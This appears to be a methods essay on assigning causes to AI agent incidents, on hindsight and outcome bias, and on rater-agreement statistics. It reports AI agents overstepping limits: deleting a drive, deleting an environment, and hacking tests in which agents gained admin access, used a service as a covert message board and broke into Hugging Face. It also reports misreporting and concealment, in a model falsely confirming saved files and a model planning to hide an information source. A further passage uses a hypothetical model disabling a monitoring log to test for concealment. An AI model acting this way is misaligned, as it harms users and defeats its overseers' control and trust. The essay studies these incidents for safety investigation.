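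Some of the cases closely resemble the deleted contracts. A user asked Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear a cache, and the agent deleted the whole drive without asking for confirmation. According to the paper, the agent misinterpreted the instruction. In another case, listed under strategic deception, Claude Opus 4.6 twice confirmed that it had saved files when it had not. By Summerfield and colleagues' standard, this is deception only if the model had an accurate record of what it had done.

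A few cases have better evidence of concealment. In one, Gemini used stored information about a user, and its written reasoning then showed it planning to hide where the information came from. The evidence is still written reasoning, though, which the researchers advise treating with extra caution.

The researchers defend the collection partly because it shows behaviour in ordinary use rather than in scenarios built to provoke it. They also told the scoring model to assume an innocent error when in doubt and to exclude jokes, promotions and experiments. They compare the result to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report suspected reactions to medicines. Individual reports may be wrong, but together they can reveal something worth investigating. The researchers accept that a single incident usually can't be proved to be scheming, and that limited ability may better explain the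 most harmful incidents.

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while flagged posts rose only 1.7-fold, so more discussion of the subject doesn't fully account for the rise. But several new agents came out during those months, and nobody knows how many sessions took place without trouble. If people used agents five times as much, the same failure rate would produce roughly the same increase. Users may also have become better at posting convincing screenshots.

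The broad category suits a search for early warnings, where it is better to collect too many cases than too few, but it causes confusion when people quote the total. Even Shaffer Shane and colleagues refer at one point to an increase in "scheming incidents" and label the same 698 cases "misalignment incidents" in a chart. A database could keep the whole collection and publish separate counts for goal conflict without concealment, concealment without goal conflict, and both together. Only the last count would measure scheming as the paper defines it.

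### Turning a suspicion of concealment into a test

The three claims can also help determine whether a model that switches off a monitoring log comes under the deception clause of California's SB 53, which can apply here only if the model was concealing something.

Suppose the developer reruns the task 200 times under each of four conditions. It varies whether the log slows the work down, and whether the model has been told that supervisors read it. The invented results below would support different labels:

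| Condition | Share of runs with the log switched off, result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| Log slows the work, supervisors read it | 30% | 31% |
| Log slows the work, nobody reads it | 29% | 3% |
| Log doesn't slow the work, supervisors read it | 2% | 28% |
| Log doesn't slow the work, nobody reads it | 2% | 2% |

In result A, the model switches off the log when the log gets in the way, no matter who reads it. "Removed an obstacle to the task" would be a fair description, but it leaves open whether the model registered that it was not allowed to do this. In result B, the model switches off the log mainly when supervisors would read the log, which is strong evidence of concealment.

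Result B would still describe the model's tendency under test conditions. The original event might have been one of the few with another cause, so the rater should enter concealment as "potential" unless the original transcript also supports it. The developer could move the log somewhere the model cannot reach before this is settled.

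## Keeping knowledge of the outcome from deciding the cause

People who assign a cause to a failure usually know how it ended, and this can distort their judgement in two ways. Hindsight bias makes the outcome look more foreseeable than it was. A rater may be showing it when they write that anyone could have seen the storage company's agent would delete the contracts. Outcome bias makes a decision look worse because it ended badly. A rater shows it if they call the administrator careless for expanding the agent's permissions but would accept the same change at a company that lost nothing.

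An invented example shows the difference between hindsight bias and outcome bias. Suppose a developer's hacking tests set off 200 similar security alerts a year, and one of them precedes a serious break-in that stopping the test would have prevented. When an alert appears, the chance that a break-in will follow is 0.5%. If a break-in does harm equivalent to losing 1,000 days of staff time, letting a test continue has an expected loss of five days (0.005 × 1,000). Staff should stop the test if stopping would lose two days, even though a break-in is very unlikely. If stopping would lose 20 days, they should let the test continue, and that is still the right decision in the one case that ends badly. A rater with hindsight bias would overestimate the 0.5% chance, while a rater with outcome bias would skip the calculation and judge the decision only by whether a break-in followed.

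### How far a known ending shifts an estimate

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) reports an experiment in which students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The students estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Each of the other four groups also read that a different one of these outcomes had happened, so three of those groups received a false ending.

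In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they thought it had happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points. In one version of the experiment, the estimate for a British victory rose from 33.8% to 57.2%.

Some revision could be reasonable, since a British victory is weak evidence that the British had been stronger all along. Fischhoff therefore told another set of students to answer as if they did not know the ending. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third experiment, students who knew the ending guessed the answers of students who did not, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. An investigator faces much the same task when judging what an engineer should have foreseen.

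FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the work and two failures. Chen et al. (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a moderately large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Pinto (2024) found no significant difference, and Seda et al. (2025) concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. The effect probably exists but varies with the people and the material, so subtracting a standard ten points from a rater's estimate isn't justified. A shift of that size wouldn't make an unlikely event look certain, and it matters most when the case is close and a form offers only "foreseeable" and "not foreseeable".

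### The same care with a different ending

The best evidence of outcome bias among expert reviewers comes from anaesthesia. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 real cases of patient injury and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They randomly divided the versions between two sets and gave them to 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the study's purpose. Each reviewer saw only one version of each case and rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

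Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 cases.

PSNet's *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (2011), a US government summary, describes care with a severe outcome as "approximately 30% more likely" to be judged substandard. This wording understates the effect. If the share of reviewers who called the care substandard rose from 20% to 50%, for example, that would be an increase of 30 percentage points, but the judgement would be two and a half times as likely.

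The reviewers may have inferred from a permanent injury that the case summary left out some lapse. That would be understandable, but still a guess. Raters of English prison incidents followed a rule against coding anything a report doesn't state, and that rule would exclude such a guess.

The bias can also make raters look more reliable than they are, because a high kappa can reflect a bias they share. In Cooper's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, Frederick Cheney, one of the study's researchers, describes related work in which pairs of reviewers agreed only slightly about care that led to temporary injuries, but showed fair to good agreement when the injuries were permanent. Cheney attributed this to reviewers' tendency to condemn care after a permanent injury, which would make them agree whether or not the care was poor.

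An AI database could reduce this problem with little extra work by having one person rate severity and another assign the cause. The person assigning the cause can judge the administrator's decision without knowing whether the company recovered the 3,140 files from a backup.

### How a known ending changes the cause label

Once people know the ending, facts that point towards it stand out. Fischhoff's students used a seven-point scale to rate how relevant each fact in the account was. One fact was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated it 5.78 on average, compared with 4.11 for those who thought the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 for those who knew no ending. Some of this difference makes sense, because a fact can matter more to one ending than another. But the ratings still varied with the reported ending when Fischhoff told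 students to disregard it.

An agent's log can contain thousands of lines, and in a few of them the agent may express doubt about whether an action is allowed. After a disaster, an investigator can find those lines in minutes and may conclude that any monitor should have caught them. To check this, the investigator would need to know how often similar lines appear in runs that end harmlessly, because lines that appear in a third of those runs would be a poor warning.

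Knowing the outcome also encourages investigators to work backwards from the harm, which leads them first to the last person or model that acted. Fischhoff compares this to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the wrong turns that someone coming from the entrance could have taken. In the storage case, an investigator working backwards first finds the agent's deletion command, while one who starts from the day the product team dropped the confirmation screen finds several decisions before the deletion that could have gone differently.

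A good outcome can hide bad decisions in the same way. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed records of 96 heart patients' past hospital stays to AI systems, releasing the evidence in the order doctors could have known it. The systems often reached an acceptable final diagnosis. Based on physicians' ratings of a sample, an estimated 55% of those runs included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm (95% confidence interval 43% to 67%). A hospital that investigated only the runs with a wrong diagnosis would miss these decisions, and a company that investigates only its agents' disasters will likewise miss bad decisions in runs that ended well.

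### Coding the decision of 27 June twice

According to OpenAI, a monitoring tool flagged systematic probing of the company's research network on 27 June 2026. Staff looked into the alert a week before OpenAI's package service failed. They traced the probing to ExploitGym, the hacking test during which OpenAI's models later broke into Hugging Face. They also linked it to agents that were using the package service to leave each other messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test "was not required".

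They did not yet know that agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before. The access was discovered on 5 July. The table codes the decision with and without knowledge of what followed.

| Question | With only what responders knew on 27 June | With the later intrusion known |
|---|---|---|
| What did staff do? | Let a hacking test continue after an alert | Let agents continue on a path towards a break-in |
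| What was the warning? | Agents were using an internal service in ways nobody intended | The first stage of an attack |
| Was the decision reasonable? | Not yet examined: depends on OpenAI's rules for stopping a test | No, staff failed to contain the agents |
| What contributed? | Agents shared a service that they could misuse | The same, plus undetected administrator access and leaders who did not know about the message board |
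| Did it lead to the intrusion? | Does not arise | Potentially |

The right-hand column is better in one respect, because it includes contributing factors that nobody had noticed in June. Investigators looked for these factors because they knew about the intrusion, and the entries belong in the record. A rater can use the outcome to find such factors, but should judge the decision by what the staff could have known at the time.

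Even when the outcome is left out, the responders may still be at fault. The agents had already gone beyond their test when they turned a package service into a message board, and a cautious team might have stopped the run for that reason alone. In late May, another team at OpenAI had also seen an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission. The responders' advice is harder to defend if they knew this, and if they did not, OpenAI had failed to pass on a warning. The original alert record might show whether they knew, and it would be better evidence than an account OpenAI wrote two months later.

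The link between the decision and the intrusion is also weaker than it looks. OpenAI took the damaged service offline on 5 July, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion began the next day and involved a separate, previously unknown flaw. If staff had stopped the test on 27 June and made the same repairs, the agents might have found that flaw anyway. An earlier stop could still have helped by giving leaders time to learn about the message board, which they were not aware of when testing resumed. A rater should therefore call the 27 June decision a potential contributing factor and examine the 7 July decision to resume at least as closely.

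OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI expanded that monitoring after the incident, so catching this case is a fairly easy test. A better check would be to run the monitor on all of June's tests and count how many harmless runs it also flags.

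A new rule at OpenAI should make the next such decision easier to judge. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A rater can then compare what they did with a standard set before anyone knew the outcome.

### Investigators find what their method looks for

An investigator's method can also influence which cause they find, before any evidence comes in. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) studied eight accident-investigation manuals and summed up the problem as "what you look for is what you find". Each manual is based on a model of how accidents happen, and that model determines which causes an investigator will look for. Investigators using a manual with a chapter on staff training and nothing on purchasing will find many training causes. Lundberg and colleagues compared the manuals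 but did not have investigators apply different manuals to the same accident, so their study is more useful for explaining how the effect would work than for measuring its size.

Monitoring equipment can also bias which cause reviewers choose. In a collection of American anaesthesia claims, Cheney noticed that "inadequate ventilation" was the most common cause label for serious injuries. But reviewers rarely chose it when the patient had been wearing a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood. Cheney thought the oximeter showed a shortage of oxygen that would otherwise have gone unrecognised. The patients may have had similar problems, but reviewers named the cause that the equipment could detect. Agents' logs bias cause labels towards "model error" in the same way.

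Developers are now building accident models into automatic tools. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) uses a language model to find the "SINGLE critical step" that made an agent's run fail. Under its instructions, the model should avoid choosing a later step that only repeats an earlier mistake, and should prefer the earliest of several similar candidates. This sensibly guards against blaming whoever acted last, but the method assumes that there is one critical step and that it happened during the run. In the storage company's case, the tool could never identify the dropped confirmation screen or the administrator's change to the agent's account, because both happened before the agent started work.

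*CoLFA* (2026) goes further and holds the agent that took the decisive step responsible. This helps find a faulty component in a team of agents, but as a cause label for an incident it would leave out everyone who was not an agent.

According to a commentary printed with Fischhoff's paper in 2003, people who reconstruct chains of causes are particularly vulnerable to hindsight bias, but people who instead study the constraints on everyday work are vulnerable too. Changing the method does not remove the problem, so a record should include the method used and the kinds of cause that method cannot detect.

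### Amazon and the Kiro agent

People can also distort a cause label for their own gain. In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, stopped working. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on.

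Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only a tool customers use to track cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* quotes the company's argument that AI was involved by coincidence and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon added that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts.

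The two accounts are compatible. Amazon's published statement does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the Financial Times' sources could be right about the deletion even if an engineer had far too much access. The accounts conflict only if a form has one field for the cause and the choices are "human" and "AI". With separate fields, a rater can record both:

| Field | Entry | Source | Confidence |
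|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A cost-tracking service was unavailable in one Chinese region | Amazon | Known |
| Observed failure | Kiro deleted an environment | Financial Times' sources | Potential |
| Contributing factor | A staff member had wider permissions than expected | Amazon | Presence known; effect potential |
| Approval | Whether Kiro asked, and who agreed | Amazon holds the records | Not yet examined |
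| Reason for the deletion | Why Kiro preferred it to a smaller change | Amazon holds the records | Not yet examined |

The approval entry matters most because Amazon's description of Kiro's default settings does not establish what happened that day. If Kiro asked and an engineer approved the deletion without reading the request, "user error" would fairly describe one cause. If the engineer's permissions let Kiro go ahead without asking, the label covers a mistake in setting up access but not the agent's choice. "User" is also ambiguous, since the person who ran Kiro may not have configured the permissions.

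A version of the substitution test can check Amazon's claim that any tool could have caused the outage. Amazon could give engineers and other tools the same task with the same permissions on a copy of the system, and count how often they delete the environment. If experienced engineers almost never delete it, Kiro's choice was a cause in its own right. If they delete it about as often as Kiro does, Amazon is right that AI's involvement was a coincidence.

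Amazon has an interest in its answer because it sells Kiro by subscription, and Engadget reports that Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use among employees. The Financial Times' sources were anonymous, so readers can't tell what interests they had. One senior AWS employee told the newspaper that recent AI-related outages had been "small but entirely foreseeable". The employee said this after the outages, so hindsight bias could have influenced that judgment. A dated message from before December that warned about Kiro's permissions would be much stronger evidence of foreseeability.

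Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems. Like tighter permissions in the storage case, this would help no matter which account is closer to the truth, so the repair does not settle the argument either.

### Hindsight in language models

Companies increasingly use language models to read incident reports, so it matters whether the models have hindsight bias. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested this with 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. The models estimated the probability of an outcome before learning what had happened and, in separate sessions, after learning it.

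When Jhang showed the models the outcome but told them to set it aside, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at two settings) all gave slightly lower estimates than they had without the outcome. When they saw the outcome without that instruction, Sonnet 5.5's estimates were 3.93 points higher than with it, and Gemini's were 0.85 points higher at one setting. Part of each difference only offsets the drop that came with the instruction, so these differences don't measure hindsight bias.

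These results are encouraging, but the task was narrow. The situations came from a public dataset that the models may have seen in training, and none involved assigning a cause or judging a decision. Jhang also cites Matsuura et al. (2026), who found shifts consistent with hindsight when models compared the timelines of clinical cases.

Instructions to ignore information work badly in some other settings. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model on yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. It compared each answer with the model's answer when the text left out race and gender. On a log-odds scale, GPT-4.1's answers differed from these blind answers by an average of 3.85 with no instruction, 4.64 when the model was told to ignore race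 and gender, and 9.24 when it was asked what it would have decided if it had not known them. The instructions reduced some of the average favouritism between groups, but they moved individual answers further from the blind ones.

Both models are older than Jhang's, and race is a different kind of information from an outcome. Still, removing information is safer than asking a model to disregard it, and an outcome is easy to remove because a new session contains no record of it. The redacted text still needs to be checked. When Christian and Mazor let the models write their own redacted questions and told them to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 33% of the questions and Qwen in 78%.

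A developer can use Caplan and colleagues' design to test its own model rater. It would write two versions of each report, one in which the storage company restores its files within an hour and one in which it loses them for good, and give each version to the rater in a separate session. If the label changes from "unclear request" to "model ignored a prohibition" more often than it does when the rater reads the same version twice, the severity of the harm is affecting how the rater labels the cause.

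### Hiding the outcome and releasing it in stages

The Caplan study gives a strong reason to hide severity from human raters too. Hiding the fact that a failure occurred is harder, because people seldom review a decision unless something has gone wrong. A company can address this by including decisions that ended well in the review. If raters call the permissions on 20 harmless accounts reasonable but condemn identical permissions on the account used to delete the contracts, they have probably learned or inferred the outcome.

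Raters who work on the same case should not see one another's labels either. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines how earlier scores influence a language model that grades other models' work. In the case where the researchers tried remedies, neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced this influence. A database can keep all earlier labels available to readers but hide them from the next rater until that rater has finished.

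A rater who must eventually know the outcome can receive the record in stages, as the clinicians in the hospital study did. They scored each decision in time order, using only the evidence available at that point. When the timing of a fact was uncertain, Chen and colleagues released it at the latest plausible day, so that any mistake would withhold information and not leak it. In a related test of how AI systems respond to correction, clinicians had to lock their ratings before they could see the corrections. For an AI incident, the procedure could be:

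1. Someone who will not rate the case dates each piece of evidence by when staff could first have known it.
2. The rater reads up to the decision, writes down what might happen next and judges whether the decision was reasonable.
3. The rater locks that judgement.
4. The rater learns the outcome and adds any contributing factors it brings to light, giving a reason for each change.

Chen and colleagues did not measure how well staging protects against hindsight. Their raters all knew the patient's final diagnosis throughout, so there was no comparison group without that knowledge. They also gave their AI judge four written rules against hindsight, including one that missing a diagnosis was not a fault until the evidence supported it. The judge still rated 50% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the physicians' standard. Hindsight may not explain that gap, since the physicians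 knew the diagnosis too, but the rules did not make the judge agree with the physicians. Staging also takes time, so a company might reserve it for cases where the label will count against someone.

Requiring raters to list alternative causes has a plausible rationale but less direct evidence behind it. One of Fischhoff's explanations for hindsight bias is that people who know the outcome struggle to imagine another, and a blank field for a second cause makes them try. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models by analysing a failure from several perspectives and combining the reasons given in repeated runs. The extra causes may still be false, and raters can fill the field with something absurd, so they should also name evidence that would support each alternative. For the Kiro outage, an alternative to "misconfigured access"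 would be "the agent chose an unnecessarily destructive change", and the supporting evidence would be a smaller change that would have worked.

Outside raters mainly reduce conflicts of interest. An investigator who doesn't work for Amazon has no reason to protect Kiro, but needs Amazon's records to find out whether Kiro asked for approval. Outside raters do much less to reduce hindsight bias. The anaesthetists in the Caplan study were judging strangers' cases, and the severity of the injury still changed their ratings by about 30 points. An outside rater should therefore receive the record in the same stages as an employee would, from someone who has no say over the label.

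## Testing whether raters agree

Two raters can read the same record in the same careful stages and still choose different causes. If this happens often, a database's totals depend on who happened to read each report. The simplest check is to have two people label the same reports separately and count how often they match. But raters who guess will sometimes match too, especially when most reports get the same answer. Kappa adjusts for this:

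**κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)**

Expected agreement is how often the raters would match if they assigned labels at random, with each rater using each label as often as they actually did.

### Two kinds of 80% agreement

Suppose two raters read 100 reports and decide whether a particular cause contributed to each failure. The table shows invented results for a common cause and a rare one.

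| | Common cause | Rare cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters answer yes | 40 | 2 |
| Only the first answers yes | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second answers yes | 10 | 10 |
| Both answer no | 40 | 78 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Expected agreement | 50% | 79% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |

For the common cause, each rater answers yes to 50 reports. At random, both would answer yes 25% of the time (0.50 × 0.50) and no 25% of the time, so expected agreement is 50%:

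κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

For the rare cause, each rater answers yes to only 12 reports. Expected agreement is 0.12 × 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.7888:

κ = (0.80 − 0.7888) / (1 − 0.7888) = 0.05

Almost all of the raters' agreement on the rare cause came from reports where neither marked it. Each rater marked it in 12 reports, but only two of those reports were the same, and random marking would have produced one or two matches. A developer who collected cases of hidden instructions, for example, would get an almost entirely different set from each rater. The low kappa correctly reflects this problem, which the 80% raw agreement obscures.

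Kappa is less informative when a cause is rare in the sample. If two raters each assign the cause to one report out of 100 and they pick different reports, they agree on 98% of reports, but kappa is slightly below zero. Two marks are too few to show whether the raters can recognise the cause, so the sample needs to include enough cases of it.

### When to use another measure

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters who each give every report exactly one label, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, even if some raters skipped reports. It can also treat some disagreements as worse than others, which is useful for confidence levels, where "low" against "high" is a bigger disagreement than "low" against "moderate". However, it does not help with rare causes. For the two invented tables, alpha is 0.60 and 0.06.

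Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates expected agreement differently. For a yes-or-no label, expected agreement is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of yes answers. For the rare cause, that is 2 × 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.21, which gives an AC1 of 0.75. This is higher than the AC1 for the common cause, which is 0.60, the same as its kappa.

That ranking is reasonable for judging how consistently the raters handled all 100 reports, but misleading for judging whether they can spot the cause. AC1 is most useful when one answer dominates and a few changed labels would swing kappa widely. It should appear beside the positive agreement, the share of yes answers that the other rater matched. This is 80% for the common cause (80 of 100 yes answers) and 17% for the rare one (4 of 24).

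In their basic form, these measures don't suit a report with several contributing factors. Analysts can treat each factor as a yes-or-no question and calculate a separate kappa for it, which also shows which factors raters disagree about most. Alternatively, they can give partial credit when raters' lists overlap. If one rater of the deleted-contracts report lists "excessive permissions" and "unclear request" and another lists only "excessive permissions", they share one of two labels, which scores 0.5. A stricter score called MASI multiplies this by two-thirds when one rater's list includes all of the other's labels and more, which gives 0.33. Analysts can use either score in Krippendorff's alpha.

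### Aviation's record

Researchers have tested HFACS, the four-level aviation scheme, many times, and the results depend heavily on what the raters had to do. Ergai made the task about as easy as possible. After a two-day workshop, 125 safety professionals sorted 95 causal factors from real accident reports, five for each of the 19 categories, so they did not have to find the causes themselves. Agreement (alpha) was 0.79 for choosing the level and 0.67 for choosing the category.

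Alpha for single categories ranged from 0.46 for decision errors to 0.82 for the physical environment and for known problems that a supervisor left alone. The individual answers show which categories raters confused. On one factor, 66% of raters chose decision error and 31% chose skill-based error. On another, 58% chose resource management and 39% chose organisational process. On a third, raters chose 11 different categories, and the most common one got 22% of the answers.

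Whether these results are good depends on the scale, and Ergai applied two common ones. On Landis and Koch's scale, five of the 19 categories showed only "moderate" agreement and the rest did better. On Krippendorff's stricter scale, nine were unreliable. In a later journal article, Ergai and co-authors, who included both of HFACS's creators, concluded that the scheme was reliable. They also had raters repeat the task after two weeks. The raters agreed with their own earlier labels only slightly more than with other people's, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from categories that are hard to apply rather than from lasting differences of opinion.

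Agreement varies similarly on real accident files. Li and Harris (2005), in *HFACS analysis of ROC air force aviation accidents*, classified 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force from 1978 to 2002 under 18 categories. Kappas ranged from 0.440 to 0.826 across the categories, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

The US military uses a version of HFACS with 147 detailed codes. O'Connor (2008) gave 123 naval aviators training as safety officers an account of one of two real accidents and asked them to identify its causes. For the accident with a fixed-wing aircraft, only seven codes were chosen by at least half the raters. None reached O'Connor's threshold of 0.6 on a scale where, as with kappa, 0 means random answers and 1 means perfect agreement. Of the 139 codes that most raters rejected, 72% reached the threshold. "Checklist error" was one of the most popular choices, at 71%,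 but two raters picked at random would have given the same answer on it only about 58% of the time.

A high overall agreement figure can hide disagreement about which codes apply. O'Connor, Walliser and Philips (2010), in *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, had 22 officers classify an incident from an interview with someone involved in it. The mean kappa was 0.75, but at least half the raters agreed on 84.4% of the codes they left out and on only 22.5% of the codes they selected. Most of the 147 codes plainly do not apply to any one incident. Agreement to reject them is real and counts toward kappa, but it doesn't help prevent the next accident.

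These military studies led to a dispute about HFACS as a whole. In *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), two of whom had created HFACS, reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most reported acceptable reliability. Agreement was higher when raters had more training and when researchers had changed the original scheme less.

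Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, wrote to the journal that the review had misrepresented three military papers by relying on their overall figures. By Burnham's count, only six of the 14 papers had specifically examined agreement between raters. Five of those found HFACS unreliable, and the sixth had only two raters. Burnham added that the Air Force had stopped coding less serious ground accidents (classes C and D) in October 2015 because the military version was unreliable.

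Shappell replied that the military had added the 147 codes and that an organisation should try cutting them back before abandoning the framework. He also gave reasons why some studies had found low agreement, including that raters had to identify the causes before classifying them.

Shappell is right that poor agreement on 147 codes does not prove that raters would disagree on 19 categories. But in practice investigators have to identify causes before they classify them, so a test that skips this step will overstate how well they agree. Specialist knowledge may not improve agreement. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* describes a test in a small military air traffic control organisation, where both controllers and human factors specialists showed low agreement at the category level.

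UNSW, an Australian university, reports that recommendations from Nikki Olsen's doctoral research raised reliability by more than 20% across all levels of a classification system. If raters agree poorly in the first test of an AI failure database, its maintainers should therefore rewrite the classification rules and test again.

### The clinical record

Hospital studies separate the two steps more clearly. Analysts who use PRISMA, a Dutch method based on causal trees, first find the root causes and then classify them. In *Analysis of unintended events in hospitals*, Smits, Janssen and colleagues (2009) took 300 reports that experienced analysts had already worked through and had them analysed again. They used half of the reports to test how consistently analysts found the causes and the other half to test how consistently they classified them.

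| What the analysts had to agree on | Result |
|---|---|
| Description of the root causes | 54% matched, 17% partly matched, 29% did not match |
| Number of root causes | Kappa 0.46 |
| Main group for each root cause | Kappa 0.71 |
| Subcategory for each root cause | Kappa 0.63 |

In their emergency-department paper, Smits and colleagues give two of these figures as 0.45 and 0.70, a difference too small to matter.

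Most disagreements about classification concerned external causes, meaning those outside the department or hospital. Smits and colleagues recommended merging all external causes into one category. That would probably raise kappa, but at the storage company it would put the outsider's planted instruction under the same label as a fault in the supplier's model. Any organisation can increase agreement by merging categories, but raters with only one category would agree perfectly without distinguishing any causes.

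Two studies of the World Health Organization's scheme report high agreement between raters, but on incident types rather than causes. De Feijter and colleagues obtained a kappa of 0.73 when a second researcher classified 10% of the reports that the first had classified alone. A report could have up to three incident types, but Cohen's kappa allows only one, so they compared the first type each rater gave. The kappa therefore doesn't measure agreement on the other types.

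In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025), two researchers classified 20 Australian hospital investigations together and then 40 separately. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.95 for the main incident type and 0.82 for a more detailed description of what went wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.95 runs from 0.88 to 1.02, but kappa cannot exceed 1, so the interval is only a rough approximation with 40 cases. The investigation reports averaged more than 21 pages, so the raters had far more information than a typical AI incident report provides.

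Bowditch and colleagues report no kappa for contributing factors, so they give no measure of agreement for their main finding, that 47% of these factors concerned people rather than other parts of the system. One researcher coded each investigation, and the team settled unclear cases in weekly meetings and recorded its decisions in a codebook. Meetings and codebooks can make coding more consistent, but checking whether they did requires a second, independent coding of the same investigations.

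### Sorting causes and finding them

Across these studies, raters agree more when they are given a cause to classify than when they have to identify it themselves. The PRISMA results are the most direct evidence, because the same study tested both steps on reports from one database. The comparison is inexact because a kappa for the number of causes treats "one or two" as just as serious a disagreement as "one or four", so it may understate how well the analysts agreed. But 29% of the descriptions did not match at all, which the choice of statistic can't explain.

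The two HFACS tasks also point the same way, although the military raters had many more codes to choose from, which would reduce agreement by itself. Two studies from other fields fit too:

- Davies, Wallace and colleagues, in *The creation of a new minor event coding system*, examined how a hazardous British industry coded its minor events. The system produced repeatable data, but its conclusions about causes failed a reliability trial, and the researchers decided to build a new model.
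- Goode, Salmon and colleagues, in *A Test of a Systems Theory-Based Incident Coding Taxonomy for Risk Managers*, asked risk managers in outdoor recreation to find the causes in incident reports and then code them. The managers could do this for the broad categories but had trouble at the two more detailed levels.

When investigators must both find a cause and label it, disagreements at each step combine. Suppose two investigators find the same cause 70% of the time, and when they do, they give it the same label 80% of the time. They will produce the same labelled cause only 56% of the time (0.70 × 0.80). A scheme's designers could truthfully report 80% agreement on labels, even though an incident database would get only 56% agreement on labelled causes.

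The deleted contracts show why finding a cause is harder than classifying it. Nearly any rater who reads "an administrator gave the agent's account wider rights than the design allowed" will choose a configuration category. But a rater who starts from the agent's log may never open the account settings, and so miss this cause.

### Three AI kappas

Researchers who propose schemes for classifying AI failures often report a kappa, but usually with too little detail to show how well a new rater would do. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) sorts 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database into eight types of failure. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) sorts 150 failures of systems that combine several AI components into 23 modes. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts 50 cases, 14 of them composites written for the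 study, into six classes.

| Study | Kappa | How the researchers got it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 0.71 | Two authors labelled two rounds of 50 incidents | They discussed their labels during the rounds, and the figure does not cover all 874 |
| Paul and Nandy | 0.84 | Two researchers coded each incident, then reconciled their codes twice | The figure comes from after the reconciliation |
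| Bajaj | 1.00 | An outside engineer labelled 20 incidents | The sample is tiny, and the engineer wrote a paper that Bajaj cites |

Discussion can improve labels, but agreement measured afterward is a poor guide to how consistently other people would apply the written rules. Suppose two raters match on 70 of 100 reports, then discuss the other 30 and settle 20 of them. They now agree on 90, but a third person using the same written rules will probably match them on closer to 70. Paul and Nandy do not give the kappa from before their reconciliation, which a company considering their scheme would need. They also accepted only incidents with a documented root cause analysis, so much of the work of finding causes was already done.

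Rare categories are another problem for the study by Gao and colleagues. They found reliability failures in 440 of the 874 incidents but problems with a model's original training data in only four. A random sample of 100 incidents would usually include at most one of those four, so a kappa from two rounds of 50 is almost no evidence of whether raters can recognise such problems. Gao and colleagues also allowed several labels per incident, so a reader would need to know how they fitted these into Cohen's kappa.

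One clear strength of Bajaj's test is that the engineer saw only the definitions and the incident descriptions, and sent in the labels without any discussion. But 20 matches out of 20 are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 83%, which would make kappa about 0.79. Bajaj's disclosed connection with the engineer doesn't show bias, but two specialists in the same narrow field may share assumptions that a database editor or a hospital's safety officer would not.

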